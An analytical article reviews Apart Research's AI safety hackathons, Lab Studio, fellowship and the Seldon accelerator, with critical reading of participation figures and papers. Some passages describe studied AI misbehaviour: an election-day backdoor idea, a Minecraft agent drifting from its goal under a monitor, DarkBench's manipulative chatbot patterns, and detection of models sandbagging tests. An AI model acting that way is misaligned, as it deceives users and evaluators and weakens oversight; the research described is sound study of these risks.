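# Apart Research in 2024 and 2025: hackathons, the Lab Studio and the appeals for funding

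## What Apart Research is and how its hackathons work

Apart Research is a non-profit that recruits people into AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. Its main recruiting tool is the research hackathon, a weekend in which small teams, online or at local sites, run a short study and hand in a report. Esben Kran, an AI safety researcher and entrepreneur, co-founded Apart in 2022. In 2024 he led it with Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier, a physicist by training who had worked at ARC Evals, the research group now called METR. By mid-2025 Kran had moved to an advisory role and Hoelscher-Obermaier was research director.

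Apart Research works remotely by default because of the people it wants to reach. In a late 2024 application on Manifund, a website where projects ask the public for donations, it named its target group as senior professionals with technical skills, who might not be able to relocate or explore a new career full-time. A weekend event lets them try the work without quitting their jobs.

The hackathon, which Apart also calls a "sprint", is the first stage of its "pipeline". Promising teams go on to the Lab Studio, where they write up their project and draft a research proposal over four to six weeks. Some then enter the Lab Fellowship, a part-time remote programme that lasts several months and aims to produce a published paper. Apart added the Studio in late 2024; until then, teams went straight from hackathon to fellowship. Each stage admits fewer people than the one before. In November 2025,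 Apart defended this narrowing as deliberate, arguing that people who leave early still take some research experience with them and that staff can concentrate on the strongest projects.

### A weekend, step by step

The format has changed little since October 2022, when Kran announced a hackathon on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside an AI model) in *Join the interpretability research hackathon*. Teams of up to six people could spend a weekend that November on a small study and submit it as a PDF for a panel to judge. The AI and democracy hackathon of 3–5 May 2024 is a useful example because Kran published its timetable in *Demonstrate and evaluate risks from AI to society*.

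Apart starts with a theme, often one that a partner organisation wants explored. In May 2024 the task was to demonstrate concrete ways AI could damage democratic institutions. Kran suggested a few projects, such as a language model with hidden behaviour that activates on election day, or software agents that skew opinion polls. Apart also supplies starter code. In a comment under *College technical AI safety hackathon retrospective*, a student organiser's account of an event at Georgia Tech, Kran wrote that participants should be able to get to something worth submitting by copying the code and typing two commands. Small changes then make the project original. According to Kran, people rarely submit the template itself.

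The weekend opened at 7 pm Central European Time on Friday with an introduction and a talk by an expert. People then split into teams of one to five and started work at 8.30. Mentors were available to answer questions. The deadline was 4 am on Monday, which is Sunday evening in California, so teams had about 55 hours. Kran has found that matching people who arrive without a team works better by research idea than by background, and is best done online before the event starts.

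Kran insists on keeping the hackathons to one weekend. If an event runs longer, people with jobs stay away because they expect to lose to those who have the weekdays free. Kran also claims that people given three weeks put in much less time than people given one weekend. One-day events have rarely produced anything beyond brainstorming. Teams often start Sunday without working code and finish a prize-winning project by the evening.

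Judges then score the reports, usually on some version of three criteria: whether the project advances the topic, whether it would make the world safer from AI, and whether the work is sound and reproducible. For a hackathon on the security of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own), the first criterion became whether a reader would learn more about how to detect or resist agents, or build safer ones. Some judges are stricter than others, and Apart has corrected for this at least once. *Can startups be impactful in AI safety* describes a late-summer 2024 hackathon on founding AI safety companies, where a statistical model that adjusted for reviewer bias determined the winners.

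In May 2024, the awards and the teams' short talks followed on the Wednesday. Apart uses the judges' reviews to decide which teams to invite to the next stage. The judging had grown by 2026. *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to have more than 40 judges at a single event and to check every submission for dangerous information before publishing it.

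Judges assess the report and ignore the CV because someone with ten years in security engineering or physics may have no publications on AI safety and know nobody in the field, so a conventional application would probably fail. Teams all write their reports in the same weekend and on the same theme, which lets judges compare them directly. Apart also says that the method finds people in countries the field has neglected and favours teams that work fast.

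I would expect a fair amount of noise in it, though.

One weekend is a small sample of a participant's work, and a team report doesn't show who did what. In an early 2024 application, Apart Research listed poor selection of fellows among the ways its programme could fail, and proposed a trial phase as one remedy.

### Code Red

Apart's favourite example of the model is the Code Red hackathon, which it ran with METR on 22–24 March 2024. METR tests whether AI systems can act autonomously in ways that might become dangerous, and it needs many test tasks to do so. Apart Research's *Join the AI evaluation tasks bounty hackathon* gave the examples of monitoring a graphics-chip seller's website and sending an alert when stock arrives, and of compiling the email addresses of employees at 20 companies who can authorise purchases above $10,000.

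METR paid participants for several levels of contribution. A good idea for a task earned $20. A good specification, estimated to take two to six hours, earned $200. It had to include the prompt, the tools and information available to the AI or person taking the test, and the author's own assessment of the task. METR paid the most for implementations, which are tasks written in code in its standard format and tried out on a simple agent. It offered three times what a human professional would earn for doing the task, plus a bonus, so a task that takes an engineer ten hours could earn up to $4,500. A person also had to run through the task with the same materials and tools. Safe AI Lausanne, which ran a local site, asked participants to sign an agreement to keep tasks out of AI training data, because a task can't fairly test a model that was trained on it.

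Apart counted 168 participants, 230 new ideas, 108 specifications and 28 implementations. One implementation for every six participants seems respectable given the work involved. Participants could also build on ideas already in METR's database, so the three outputs are not strictly successive stages. Apart later described the event as having produced "hundreds of Tasks for METR". This fits the earlier count only if ideas and specifications qualify as tasks, or if the 28 implementations included large families of tasks.

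Ten participants, all of whom had contributed implementations, became Apart fellows. Six were moving out of careers in technology and cybersecurity, and four were still students. Code Red was somewhat unusual among Apart's hackathons because METR knew exactly what it needed and paid by the piece. In most of the others, participants write an open-ended research report and compete for a few prizes.

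### From elections to economics

Apart's hackathon themes varied widely over these two years. A hackathon on 1–2 June 2024, which appears in LessWrong's *Apart Research* list of posts, covered computational mechanics, a theory from physics about how systems store and process information. The agent security hackathon followed that autumn, with a local site at CEEALAR, a residence in Blackpool for people working on such problems. CEEALAR advertised the event on its *Agent Security Hackathon* page.

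At a hackathon in late 2024, participants tried out interpretability tools from the company Goodfire. The tracks listed in *Reprogramming AI Models Hackathon*, an invitation from the Groningen group AISIG, included finding the features a model uses internally, changing them to see what happens, and building dashboards to monitor the results. The hackathon on 25–27 April 2025 was about economics, and CEEALAR's *Economics of Transformative AI Hackathon* (2025) invited people to develop economic models of what advanced AI might do. This range of subjects suits Apart, which wants physicists, biologists and economists to use what they already know.

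Apart held its largest event of the period on 21–23 November 2025 with BlueDot Impact, which trains people for work on AI risk. The theme was "defensive acceleration", which means speeding up protective technology to keep pace with new threats. Projects could cover anything from DNA synthesis screening to AI models that monitor other AI models.

### Counting participants

Apart called the November event the biggest AI safety hackathon to date, with "1000+ participants". That number almost certainly counts sign-ups. Apart published it during the event, and the London registration page, BlueDot Impact's *def/acc hackathon* (2025), had already advertised "1000+ builders worldwide". At least two local sites also required visitors to register with Apart centrally, so the central list would include them.

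The local figures are much smaller. The San Francisco page, BlueDot Impact's *DEF/ACC Hackathon* (2025), lists 156 attendees, and the Montréal page, *Defensive Acceleration Hackathon*, lists five. London expected more than 70. These figures don't show total attendance, because fifteen local groups took part and many people joined online, but they don't support reading "1000+" as a headcount.

Apart's running totals need the same care. The table takes them from Apart's Manifund applications (including one from mid-2025), its November 2025 appeal, its early 2026 Meetup profile, and a post by Kamil Alaa, who runs its operations.

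| Date of figure | Events | Participants | Projects submitted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 19 | 1,248 | 209 | Apart Research |
| Late 2024 | 20+ | 2,100+ or 1,800+ | 350+ or 340+ | Apart Research |
| Mid-2025 | 42 | 3,500+ | not given | Apart Research |
| November 2025 | 45 | 5,000+ | 485 | Apart Research |
| Early 2026 | 55 | 6,000+ | not given | Apart Research |
| April 2026 | 55+ | 7,000+ | not given | Kamil Alaa |

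The number of hackathons did grow, but the reported totals are not fully consistent. The late 2024 application gives two different totals, the lower one in Kran's biography. In November 2025 Apart reported five hackathons since its June impact report, which would bring the earlier total of 42 to 47, not 45. The total then rose by ten within a few months, although Apart had been running roughly one hackathon a month. Apart may have begun to count events differently.

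The number of people who did research at Apart's hackathons is probably well below the headline number of participants. In November 2025 Apart had more than ten participants for every report. Teams have at most five members, so even if every team had been full, only about half of the 5,000 participants could have been named on a report. The AI and democracy hackathon had 153 sign-ups, about 60 people who submitted something and 23 final entries. The hackathon on founding companies had 101 sign-ups and 11 entries.

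### What local organisers saw

Two organisers have written about running such events. The first account, Yixiong's *College technical AI safety hackathon retrospective* from November 2024, covers a safety track within AI ATL, a general AI hackathon at Georgia Tech. Apart didn't run the hackathon, but it supported the track and gave a workshop on building and testing AI agents. Yixiong counted about 350 people at the event, of whom around 50, in 16 teams, entered the safety track. Only six projects were solid. The rest were mostly noise, because teams could enter as many tracks as they liked. Most of the six came from people new to AI safety, which is some evidence that beginners can produce something useful in a weekend.

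Yixiong thought a proper presence at the venue might have doubled the number of good projects. Students tended to choose their track by the end of the first day, ignored online announcements and did not want to read much. The main organisers had never really tried to understand what the safety track was for. But a general hackathon reaches people who would never sign up for one on AI safety, which was the reason for going.

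The second account, *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon* (Gelves, 2026), describes one of the event's 17 local sites in June 2026. Gelves accepted about 60 of 179 applicants; 33 came on the first day, and 25 submitted a report. Most had never done AI safety research, and only two of the 13 who answered a survey beforehand had published any.

Bogotá's 11 projects included two regional winners and two honourable mentions, and three of the 11 ranked in the top 5% of 216 submissions worldwide. New Delhi, with 21 projects, had none in the top 10%. But applicants to the Bogotá hub had to describe a problem they wanted to work on, and Gelves gave priority to people who had already engaged with the field. The hub also had expert mentors available all weekend, which Gelves believed no other site did. Its results are therefore better evidence for careful local organising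 than for open entry.

Forming teams on Friday was confusing because nobody had published a list of participants and their ideas, and one strong participant reportedly left partly for that reason. The internet connection was unreliable, teams had no free computing credits, and the best technical mentors were available only online. Sunday also clashed with a national election. In a survey afterwards, 14 of 16 respondents said they were trying to move into AI safety work, though Gelves advised treating that figure with caution. Gelves had organised the hub unpaid, alongside a full-time job, and saw organisers' lack of time as the main obstacle to keeping the group going after the weekend.

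## Hackathons for founding AI safety companies

At an Apart Research hackathon held over the weekend of about 30 August to 1 September 2024, teams submitted business plans instead of the research that most Apart hackathons produce. Apart asked them whether they could "come up with ideas that scale AI safety into impactful for-profits". It had been considering this for at least a year, and had listed "AI safety research entrepreneurship" as a theme in a 2023 request for $50,000 to run five hackathons.

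### The case for companies

After running a similar hackathon in 2025, Prince and Josh, two interns at Entrepreneurs First, a firm that helps people build start-ups, argued that a non-profit can grow only as fast as its donors allow, whereas a company can raise money from investors and earn more from customers. They described impact as magnitude times direction. In their view, people in AI safety take great care over direction but neglect magnitude. They argued that start-ups could draw on capital and talent that the field has barely used, and could employ people that existing organisations have no room for.

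But a company that grows quickly and drifts away from safety could do far more damage than a small charity that does the same. Prince and Josh admit that keeping profit in line with the mission "is tough". To reassure readers, they mostly list companies that are trying, among them Goodfire, Lakera and Workshop Labs, which sponsored their event. The existence of these companies is weak evidence that they make anyone safer.

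Apart set three conditions in advance for a company to count as helpful. Its profit motive had to be "completely aligned with improving AI safety". It needed the technical depth to shape how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work, is used. And it could not compete with the labs building AGI.

Whether a company can meet the condition on profit depends on who pays. Lakera, one of Apart's examples, protects software built on language models. A bank that bought such protection would want its chatbot to keep account details private, and so would the bank's customers. Interests diverge when the harm falls on someone other than the buyer. An AI lab that pays for a safety audit may mainly want a certificate, and an auditor that keeps failing its clients will lose them to a more lenient one. Credit-rating agencies had this problem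 before the 2008 financial crisis, because the firms selling the bonds also paid for the ratings. No customer has a commercial reason to pay the full value of preventing a catastrophe that would mostly hurt strangers. Laws on liability or mandatory testing can bring buyers' interests closer to the public's, but very few companies could meet the standard of "completely aligned".

A team's technical depth is easier to check, but it doesn't determine whether their work will make AI safer. A team that can build good monitoring for AI agents can also make those agents more reliable, and so more attractive to deploy before anyone understands them well.

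The ban on competing with the labs keeps a safety company from joining the AI race. It also leaves the labs as obvious customers, and there are few labs. A lab can build the tool itself or drop a supplier whose findings embarrass it. If the product removes the last safety objection to a release, the release may come sooner.

### The pilot

Apart's partners included the investment firm Juniper Ventures, Tangentic AI and Vectorview, a start-up that had just completed the Y Combinator accelerator. Another partner was Rudolf Laine, who was about to join def/acc, an Entrepreneurs First programme for founders of defensive technology. Kran gave the keynote, and Laine and Lukas Petersson of Vectorview gave shorter talks.

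Each team wrote a four-page report describing the problem, why the team's solution would work and the solution's key risks. Teams could also include experiments or a demonstration. Safe AI London's *Hackathon*, which advertised the London site, offered up to $1,000 in prizes and the chance to continue in a new incubation programme at Apart. Nine people attended the London site.

The 101 sign-ups led to 11 entries, or one for every nine people, compared with one for every seven at the AI and democracy hackathon that May. Two teams asked Apart to keep their projects private. Apart hoped that both were turning into companies, but it did not name them, so outsiders cannot check.

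### Correcting for strict reviewers

If each reviewer reads only some of the reports, a team can win by drawing lenient ones. The model Apart used to adjust for this was a linear mixed-effects model, which separates the quality of the work from the habits of the people scoring it. In its simplest form, the model treats every score as a sum:

score = quality of the project + leaning of the reviewer + noise

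Here is an invented example, with scores out of ten and two reviews for each project.

| Project | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C | Plain average | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8 | 6 | – | 7 | 6 |
| Q | – | 7 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| R | 7 | – | 3 | 5 | 5 |

P comes first on plain averages. But A gave P two points more than B did, and C gave Q two points fewer than B did. The scores for R fit the same pattern, with A four points above C. If B is taken as neutral, A is two points too generous and C is two points too harsh. Correcting for this puts Q ahead of P, which matches B's ranking, and B is the only reviewer who read both.

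Real scores never fit this neatly. The model is "mixed" because it treats each project's quality as a fixed number to estimate and the reviewers' leanings as random draws from a bell curve centred on zero. This makes the correction cautious, because the model pulls each estimated leaning towards zero, most strongly for reviewers who have scored only a few projects.

Apart's write-up gives neither the scores nor the exact model, so it is unclear how much the correction changed the ranking. In this simple form, the correction can't remove a bias that all reviewers share, such as a weakness for slick demonstrations, or adjust for a reviewer who is harsh on only one kind of project.

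### What the teams proposed

Artem Grigor of University College London proposed using cryptography to give each AI model a unique identity. This would let people verify which model had produced an output and trace an AI agent's actions. One familiar way to do this is a digital signature, in which the operator signs each output with a secret key and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

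Kran liked the project but wondered whether a malicious actor could forge the identities and proofs, and how a company like Facebook would use the system against fake news. A good signature scheme makes forgery very hard as long as the key stays secret. The bigger gap is that someone can run a freely downloadable model and sign nothing. Facebook would know where a signed text came from, but it couldn't tell whether an unsigned one came from a person or from a machine whose owner was hiding it. Kran also pointed out that both the model providers and the platforms would have to take part. The providers would have to do the signing, while much of the benefit would go to others, so it is hard to see why they would do it without a law requiring it.

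The AI Safety Collective, by Lye Jia Jun, Dhruba Patra and Philipp Blandfort, was a website on which AI companies would post safety problems and pay bounties for solutions. Minh Nguyen, a reviewer, had launched something similar two years earlier. Nguyen found that postings came easily at first and then leveled off, because the community is small and only a fraction of it offers bounties. Nguyen thought crowdfunding larger projects, as Manifund does, worked better.

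Kran doubted whether companies would have many problems that are valuable to solve, take little work to hand over and reveal no trade secrets or security holes. Kaggle and AIcrowd also already run similar competitions. Bounties had worked at Code Red, but METR was happy to describe its needs to strangers, and companies may not be. The team planned to start with non-catastrophic risks to attract more participants. This makes commercial sense, but a safety company could easily end up working on something else as a result.

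Mustafa Yasir of the Alan Turing Institute entered Dark Forest, a system for verifying that online content was made by a person. It combined a blockchain with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. Natalia Pérez-Campanero Antolin asked how the system reached its decisions, how accurate it was on existing data and why creators would choose it over other platforms. Nick Fitz of Juniper Ventures advised narrowing the plan to one problem and interviewing potential users and buyers. His was probably the most useful comment, since Dark Forest had no clear buyer: many readers would like to know whether a human wrote something, but few would pay for that information.

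A fourth team did have a buyer in mind. Ardy Haroen of the University of Southern California proposed selling training scenarios and human feedback to robot makers, and also expected regulation to create demand for human supervisors. Kran replied that a robotics company would consider robot training a key asset, so an outsider would have to offer a significant improvement.

Any investor might raise most of these objections. Nobody asked in the published comments whether a company would still help with safety once it had grown, although that was Apart's first condition.

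Apart came away "cautiously optimistic", and its main evidence was a testimonial from a participant, Yasir. Yasir wrote that the weekend had "completely changed my idea of what working on 'AI Safety' means" and that it was the first hackathon whose idea had stayed in mind afterwards. Apart chose this one participant's testimonial and quoted it about two weeks after the event. Together with the 11 entries, it shows that people can draft a plausible pitch in a weekend, get blunt advice on it and leave more enthusiastic, but not that companies result. Someone would have to follow the teams for a few years to find that out, and because most start-ups fail, it would prove little even if none of the 11 survived.

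The hackathon that Prince and Josh ran gives some idea of what to expect. Prince's *AI Security Hackathon* (2025) advertised a 12-hour event with BlueDot Impact on 6 September 2025, with 30 places and £2,000 in prizes. More than 160 people registered, and the organisers interviewed the most promising. Every project had to contribute to safety and be able to grow fast enough to interest venture investors. Muthu's *Hacking away at p(doom)* reports that two people applied to Entrepreneurs First afterwards, one winner was about to start a work trial at Workshop Labs, and at least one person kept working on the second-placed project. None of these results is a new company, though they are decent for a day's work by a hand-picked group.

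### The follow-up in early 2025

Apart's next entrepreneurship hackathon, in early 2025, left very little public record, and there seems to be no public list of its partners, entries or winners. CEEALAR's *AI Safety Entrepreneurship Hackathon* advertised a local site in Blackpool, which four people attended. It offered mentors, a prize and the prospect of an incubator called Pathfinders for promising teams. But the page is undated and so similar to the London advertisement that it may belong to the 2024 pilot.

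### Seldon

Seldon was the programme that did start. Kran founded it in 2025 with Finn Metz, who had worked in venture capital and private equity. It is a for-profit accelerator, so it invests in young companies and spends a few months helping their founders find customers and further funding.

Seldon's *Build the Future of AI Safety*, which appears to be an early version of its website, announced three cohorts between March 2025 and January 2026, with $500,000 to $1 million for each company, but the second batch only started in January 2026. Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Request For Startups, AI Security* gives the terms as up to $500,000 each for five to ten teams, which had to spend three months in San Francisco.

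To help pay for that batch, Seldon Labs raised money on Manifund through a SAFE, a common start-up contract in which an investor pays now for shares later. Any returns go to the funder's Manifund balance. Seldon had received $53,000 the previous year from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on risks from AI. Giving even five teams the maximum would cost $2.5 million, so Seldon must have been counting mostly on investors.

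Seldon's first batch included Andon Labs, Lucid Computing and Workshop Labs. By Seldon's account, the companies together raised more than $10 million and won contracts with Anthropic and xAI. On a Manifund fundraising page, Charbel-Raphael Segerie asked what would not have happened without Seldon. Kran, answering with a founder's own estimates, claimed at least $565,000 of direct investment, about 6% of the $10 million, and also credited Seldon with the success of Workshop Labs' funding round. The largest contribution Kran claimed was blocking a "predatory investor" who might have had a 40% chance of destroying a company's mission within two years.

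Seldon also helped companies to re-register as public benefit corporations, a legal form that lets directors weigh a public purpose against profit. This form bears on Apart's first condition, but it does more to protect directors who want to put the mission first than to make others do so. Seldon lists drift away from safety-critical problems among the most likely ways its programme could fail. *Developing the Future of AI Safety Acceleration*, another page of Seldon's apparent early website, promised to track each company's effect on safety as well as its business success, but the results Seldon has advertised are investment, sales and press coverage.

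Seldon Lab presented the second batch on 16 April 2026. Its six teams were working on autonomous cyber defence for critical infrastructure, new methods of controlling AI and cheaper tools for observing what AI systems do. Demand for such products may well grow, but BlueDot Impact's *Inside Seldon Lab* went further, telling prospective founders that AGI security would become "the second largest industry in history".

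None of the companies that Seldon names shares a name with a published entry from the 2024 pilot. Teams do rename themselves, and either of the private projects could have become a company, but the visible links between the pilot and Seldon are through the pilot's organisers and speakers. Metz and Fitz both helped with the pilot, and Fitz now advises Seldon. Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, and Laine, a co-founder of Workshop Labs, both spoke at it. The hackathon didn't turn either of them into a founder, since Petersson's start-up had already been through Y Combinator and Laine already had a place on def/acc. It may have helped Seldon's founders meet their first companies, but the field is so small that they could easily have met anyway.

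## From hackathon project to published paper: the Lab Studio and the fellowship

Before Apart Research added the Lab Studio, it had to commit months of staff time to a team based on one weekend's work. The Studio, which took its first participants in December 2024, works much like the trial phase Apart had proposed early that year. Apart later said it had added the Studio to make the pipeline more efficient.

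### Six weeks in the Studio

After the hackathon, Apart first invites the best teams to turn their report into a blog post or another polished piece within 13 to 15 days. Each team member who wants to continue fills in a form, and the others can drop out. Apart asks for a "meaningful improvement" on the hackathon report, with less jargon and better plots. The team also has to find the most similar earlier work and explain why nobody has already done what it proposes. It can add more samples or estimate how uncertain its results are, but Apart warns against trying to improve the method, because that would probably take too long. Staff comment on the draft and decide whether to admit the authors, who then make their final edits and publish.

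Participants can then spend about four weeks working on a research proposal. They can change teams for this part, and can also use the proposal as part of a funding application. Apart Research describes the Studio as "self-driven". Participants get guides and templates, and can book feedback sessions with staff in a voice channel on Discord, a chat service.

They also fill in a short form every week. Apart Research's *Weekly Progress Forms* asks how many hours they worked, what held them up, what they learned and what they would achieve in the most ambitious version of the following week. The answers go to the team's research mentor. Apart Research's *Filling Out Weekly Progress Forms* says the forms are meant partly to hold participants to account and partly to show staff where they could speed things up. The forms must also give Apart an easy way to learn who keeps working once the excitement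 of the weekend has worn off.

At the end, Apart invites the teams with the most suitable proposals to the fellowship. Reliable people whose proposals fail may get a place on another team.

Apart counted 45 people in the Studio between December 2024 and November 2025, but did not break the total down by cohort. Its guides describe the blog post as both the Studio's first phase and the application for it, so the 45 may include people who only wrote a post. According to *A Global AI Safety Research Community*, Apart's later description of the programme, 5–20% of hackathon projects are invited to the Studio, and about 40% of Studio participants go on to the fellowship. The first range fits the earlier figures. Apart's running total of hackathon reports rose by roughly 135 over the same 12 months, and 45 people in teams of three or four would make 11 to 15 teams, or around a tenth of the reports.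 If 40% of the 45 went on to the fellowship, the Studio supplied about 18 fellows in its first year.

### Diamonds in Minecraft

One such follow-up post is *Detecting AI Agent Failure Modes in Simulations*, Michael Andrzejewski's write-up of a project from the agent security hackathon of autumn 2024. He and Melwina Albuquerque had entered the project as "Diamonds are Not All You Need", and he had done the technical work.

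They gave a language model control of Minecraft, a video game whose world is made of blocks. The model had to fill an area 100 blocks wide, 100 deep and 320 high with diamond and leave everything outside it alone. Its main tool was the game's "fill" command, which places up to 32,768 blocks at once, so filling the area's 3.2 million blocks takes about 100 commands. After each set of commands, the program prompted the model to continue. The model always had access to its original instructions and its last ten actions, but not to older ones.

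In early runs the agent also tried other commands, such as ones that create chests full of diamonds. Some of these affected the world outside the boundary or crashed the game. Telling the agent to use only "fill" largely solved this, but a slower problem then appeared. The agent placed only diamond blocks for the first five to ten actions. It switched to diamond ore around action 14 and filled an area with gold ore at action 22. Over the next 20 actions it seemed to be building a castle out of gold, glass and other valuable-looking blocks. The first switch came at roughly the same point in several trials.

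Andrzejewski suspects that the model occasionally picks an unlikely word, such as "diamond_ore" instead of "diamond_block", and that the slip then stays in the recent history and makes the next one more likely. This is plausible, but the post reports no test of it. The instructions to produce as many diamonds as possible and to be creative may also have contributed. Diamond ore yields diamonds when a player mines it, so the first switch was arguably within the rules, though the gold was not. The agent also received no screenshots, and a model repeatedly prompted to "continue" without seeing what it has built might well treat the main job as done and start decorating.

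The remedy was a second model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which checked the agent's actions at intervals and repeated the goal when it detected a deviation. It kept no memory between checks, so earlier slips could not build up in its own history. The agent completed the task in all five attempts with this system and in none of five without it.

The difference is probably real, even with only five attempts in each group. If the five successes had fallen at random among the ten attempts, all of them would have landed in the second group only once in 252 times. The reliability of the fixed system is much less certain, since an agent that succeeds 60% of the time would still succeed in all five attempts about one time in 13. The experiment also can't show whether the monitoring mattered, because there were no runs in which a timer repeated the goal every few actions. Andrzejewski describes the failures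 as coming from the "initial simulations", so other changes to the set-up may have helped too. According to the post, the second model "completely eliminated" the drift but struggled to recognise subtle drift. Both could be true if it missed small deviations and the agent filled the area in the end anyway.

Andrzejewski calls goal drift "a novel and unique failure case", and contrasts it with goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns the wrong goal during training. The distinction is useful because this agent started with the right goal and lost it during a single run. But the same post cites earlier work showing that an agent's behaviour can change as its context (the text it has to take into account) gets longer, so the general effect was already known. The new part was an unusually easy demonstration of it, in which anyone can watch a diamond cube turn into a castle.

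It was probably a Studio project, though the post never mentions the Studio. Apart's staff, including Hoelscher-Obermaier (who also goes by Jason Schreiber), guided and polished it, and the result matches exactly what the Studio's first task requires. But the hackathon took place before the Studio opened, so Apart could have given this help informally.

### The fellowship

Fellows work at least ten hours a week, and more around submission deadlines. In late 2024 the fellowship took four to six months and had four stages, each ending with a piece of work for Apart Research to review. Fellows were to be lead authors of the final paper. Teams had weekly meetings and access to outside advisors.

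Apart's research project managers do most of the supervising, with occasional help from experts. This lets Apart take on teams without first finding a senior researcher for each, but it leaves much of the scientific judgement to people who may be new to the field. Fellows get computing credits and help with conference travel and grant applications, but no stipend by default. The programme is easier to combine with a job than most, but difficult for anyone who would need to be paid for those ten hours. Apart later described its participants as having a median of 4.3 years of professional experience, with 74% in jobs and the rest students.

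The fellowship grew from 17 fellows on seven projects in the first quarter of 2024 to 35 fellows on 11 projects in the third. Apart called this a doubling. The number of fellows did double, but the number of projects rose by a little over half, so the average team grew from 2.4 to 3.2 members.

The growth did not last. Apart reported more than 70 fellows during 2024. In November 2025, it reported a total of 105 since the programme began in 2023. If both figures count individuals, fewer than 35 people had joined in 2025 by then, although Apart had hoped to support more than 200 that year.

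Apart has since added fellowships in which a partner organisation sets the research agenda and supplies the mentors. Apart Research's *Applications open for the Secure Program Synthesis* describes one of these, run with Atlas Computing, in which small teams work on ways to specify what AI-written code should do and check that it does it. These programmes last about 16 weeks and fill the gap in expert supervision, but participants are no longer free to bring their own idea.

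### DarkBench

The best-known paper to come out of the hackathons is about manipulative chatbots. A "dark pattern" is a design that steers users against their own intentions, such as a subscription that is easy to start and hard to cancel. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, looked for equivalents in conversation and settled on six:

- **Brand bias:** favouring the developer's own products.
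- **User retention:** fostering a false sense of friendship.
- **Sycophancy:** bending the truth to suit the user's beliefs.
- **Anthropomorphisation:** posing as a person.
- **Harmful generation:** producing dangerous or misleading content on request.
- **Sneaking:** changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it.

The team wrote sample prompts by hand, had language models generate more in the same style and then reviewed the results, which left 660 prompts. One prompt that tests for sneaking asks the chatbot to correct the grammar of a sentence calling traditional news outlets obsolete. Softening the claim counts as sneaking. The team put every prompt once to each of 14 models, which gave 9,240 conversations. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were among the 14, then judged every conversation, including their own, for dark patterns.

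Overall, dark patterns appeared in 48% of conversations. Sneaking was the most common, at 79%, and sycophancy the least common, at 13%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest overall rate, 30%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B had the highest, 61%. These figures all match the scores from a single judge, GPT-4o. The other two judges' scores, given in the appendix, are lower.

| Judge | All six patterns | Sneaking | User retention | Sycophancy |
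|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48% | 79% | 77% | 13% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 43% | 66% | 73% | 8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32% | 49% | 49% | 4% |

Three people also annotated 1,680 examples, and the paper reports how well each judge agreed with them. It doesn't give the rate at which the people found dark patterns, *h*, but we can calculate it from the agreement figures. GPT-4o flagged 96% of the examples that people had flagged, so both flagged 0.96*h* of all examples. These made up 71% of the examples that either had flagged, so that larger group was 0.96*h* ÷ 0.71, or about 1.35*h*. The two therefore disagreed on 1.35*h* − 0.96*h* = 0.39*h*. The paper puts disagreement at 14% of examples, so *h* is about 36%.

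The same sum gives 34% with Claude's figures and 35% with Gemini's. By human standards, dark patterns probably appeared in a bit over a third of the conversations, and the published headline figure comes from the judge that flagged them most readily. The gap is wider for sneaking, which people seem to have flagged in just over half of the examples and GPT-4o in about three-quarters. GPT-4o also agreed with people least on sneaking, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

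The company ranking is more robust. Anthropic's models had the lowest overall rates whichever model was the judge, so a Claude judge favouring Claude models can't explain their lead.

Even the lower rate doesn't describe everyday use, because the prompts are designed to provoke the behaviour. In the user retention prompts, lonely people ask for a friend, and it is debatable whether a warm reply is manipulation. Harmful generation is an odd fit for the list, since a chatbot that writes an essay praising starvation diets is dangerous but doesn't necessarily serve its developer's interests. The team also had no access to the hidden instructions that companies add to their chatbot products. According to the abstract, some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their developers' products, but the outputs alone can't show that. A model might praise its maker because of what was in its training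 data.

The 14 models are now several generations old, and none was a reasoning model, the kind that works through a problem at length before answering. *DarkBench+*, by Liu, Jing and colleagues, has since extended the benchmark.

Kran and colleagues say the work began at Apart's hackathons. Kran, the first author, was running Apart at the time, so the paper is evidence that a weekend idea can grow into good research, but weaker evidence that newcomers can develop one by themselves.

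### Hacking tests and hidden abilities

Apart's leaders were also among the five people behind the Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark, or 3CB, which LessWrong lists under 5 November 2024. It measures how well AI agents can carry out cyberattacks. Kran and colleagues describe it as 15 challenges on realistic servers, chosen using a formal classification of hacking skills. The classification helps the benchmark cover different kinds of attack. But with only 15 challenges, one extra success raises a model's score by almost seven percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

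"Rethinking CyberSecEval" critiques the cybersecurity tests that Meta used for its Llama models. The team used a language model to help examine the tests. The paper grew out of the fellowships that followed the Code Red hackathon and appeared at a 2024 workshop on evaluation at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. According to Apart Research, the team presented the critique directly to Meta's staff at a conference. That is a good outcome for a workshop paper, since it reached the people who could fix the tests. Apart doesn't report whether Meta changed anything.

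Another hackathon project, which Apart Research listed among those of "surprisingly high quality", dealt with models that deliberately do badly on a test, for example to hide a dangerous ability. Its title, "Sandbag Detection through Model Degradation", suggests the method, which is to damage the model slightly and see how its score changes. Damage should lower the score of a model that is performing at its full ability. If a model is deliberately underperforming, the damage may disrupt that behaviour before it destroys the underlying skill, and the score then rises. A rise would be a warning sign even if the tester didn't know what the model could really do. The method generally requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so an outside evaluator would struggle to test a model that is only available through a company's website.

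### Counting the papers

In late 2024 Apart Research reported 13 peer-reviewed papers, with six acceptances at main conferences and nine at workshops. Those add up to 15, perhaps because two papers appeared at both. Workshops usually accept a larger share of submissions than main conferences do, and often take unfinished work. Apart named all six main-conference papers, and DarkBench became the seventh.

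| Main-conference paper | Venue |
|---|---|
| "Detecting Edit Failures in Large Language Models" | ACL 2023 |
| "Understanding Addition in Transformers" | ICLR 2024 |
| "Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts" | ACL 2024 |
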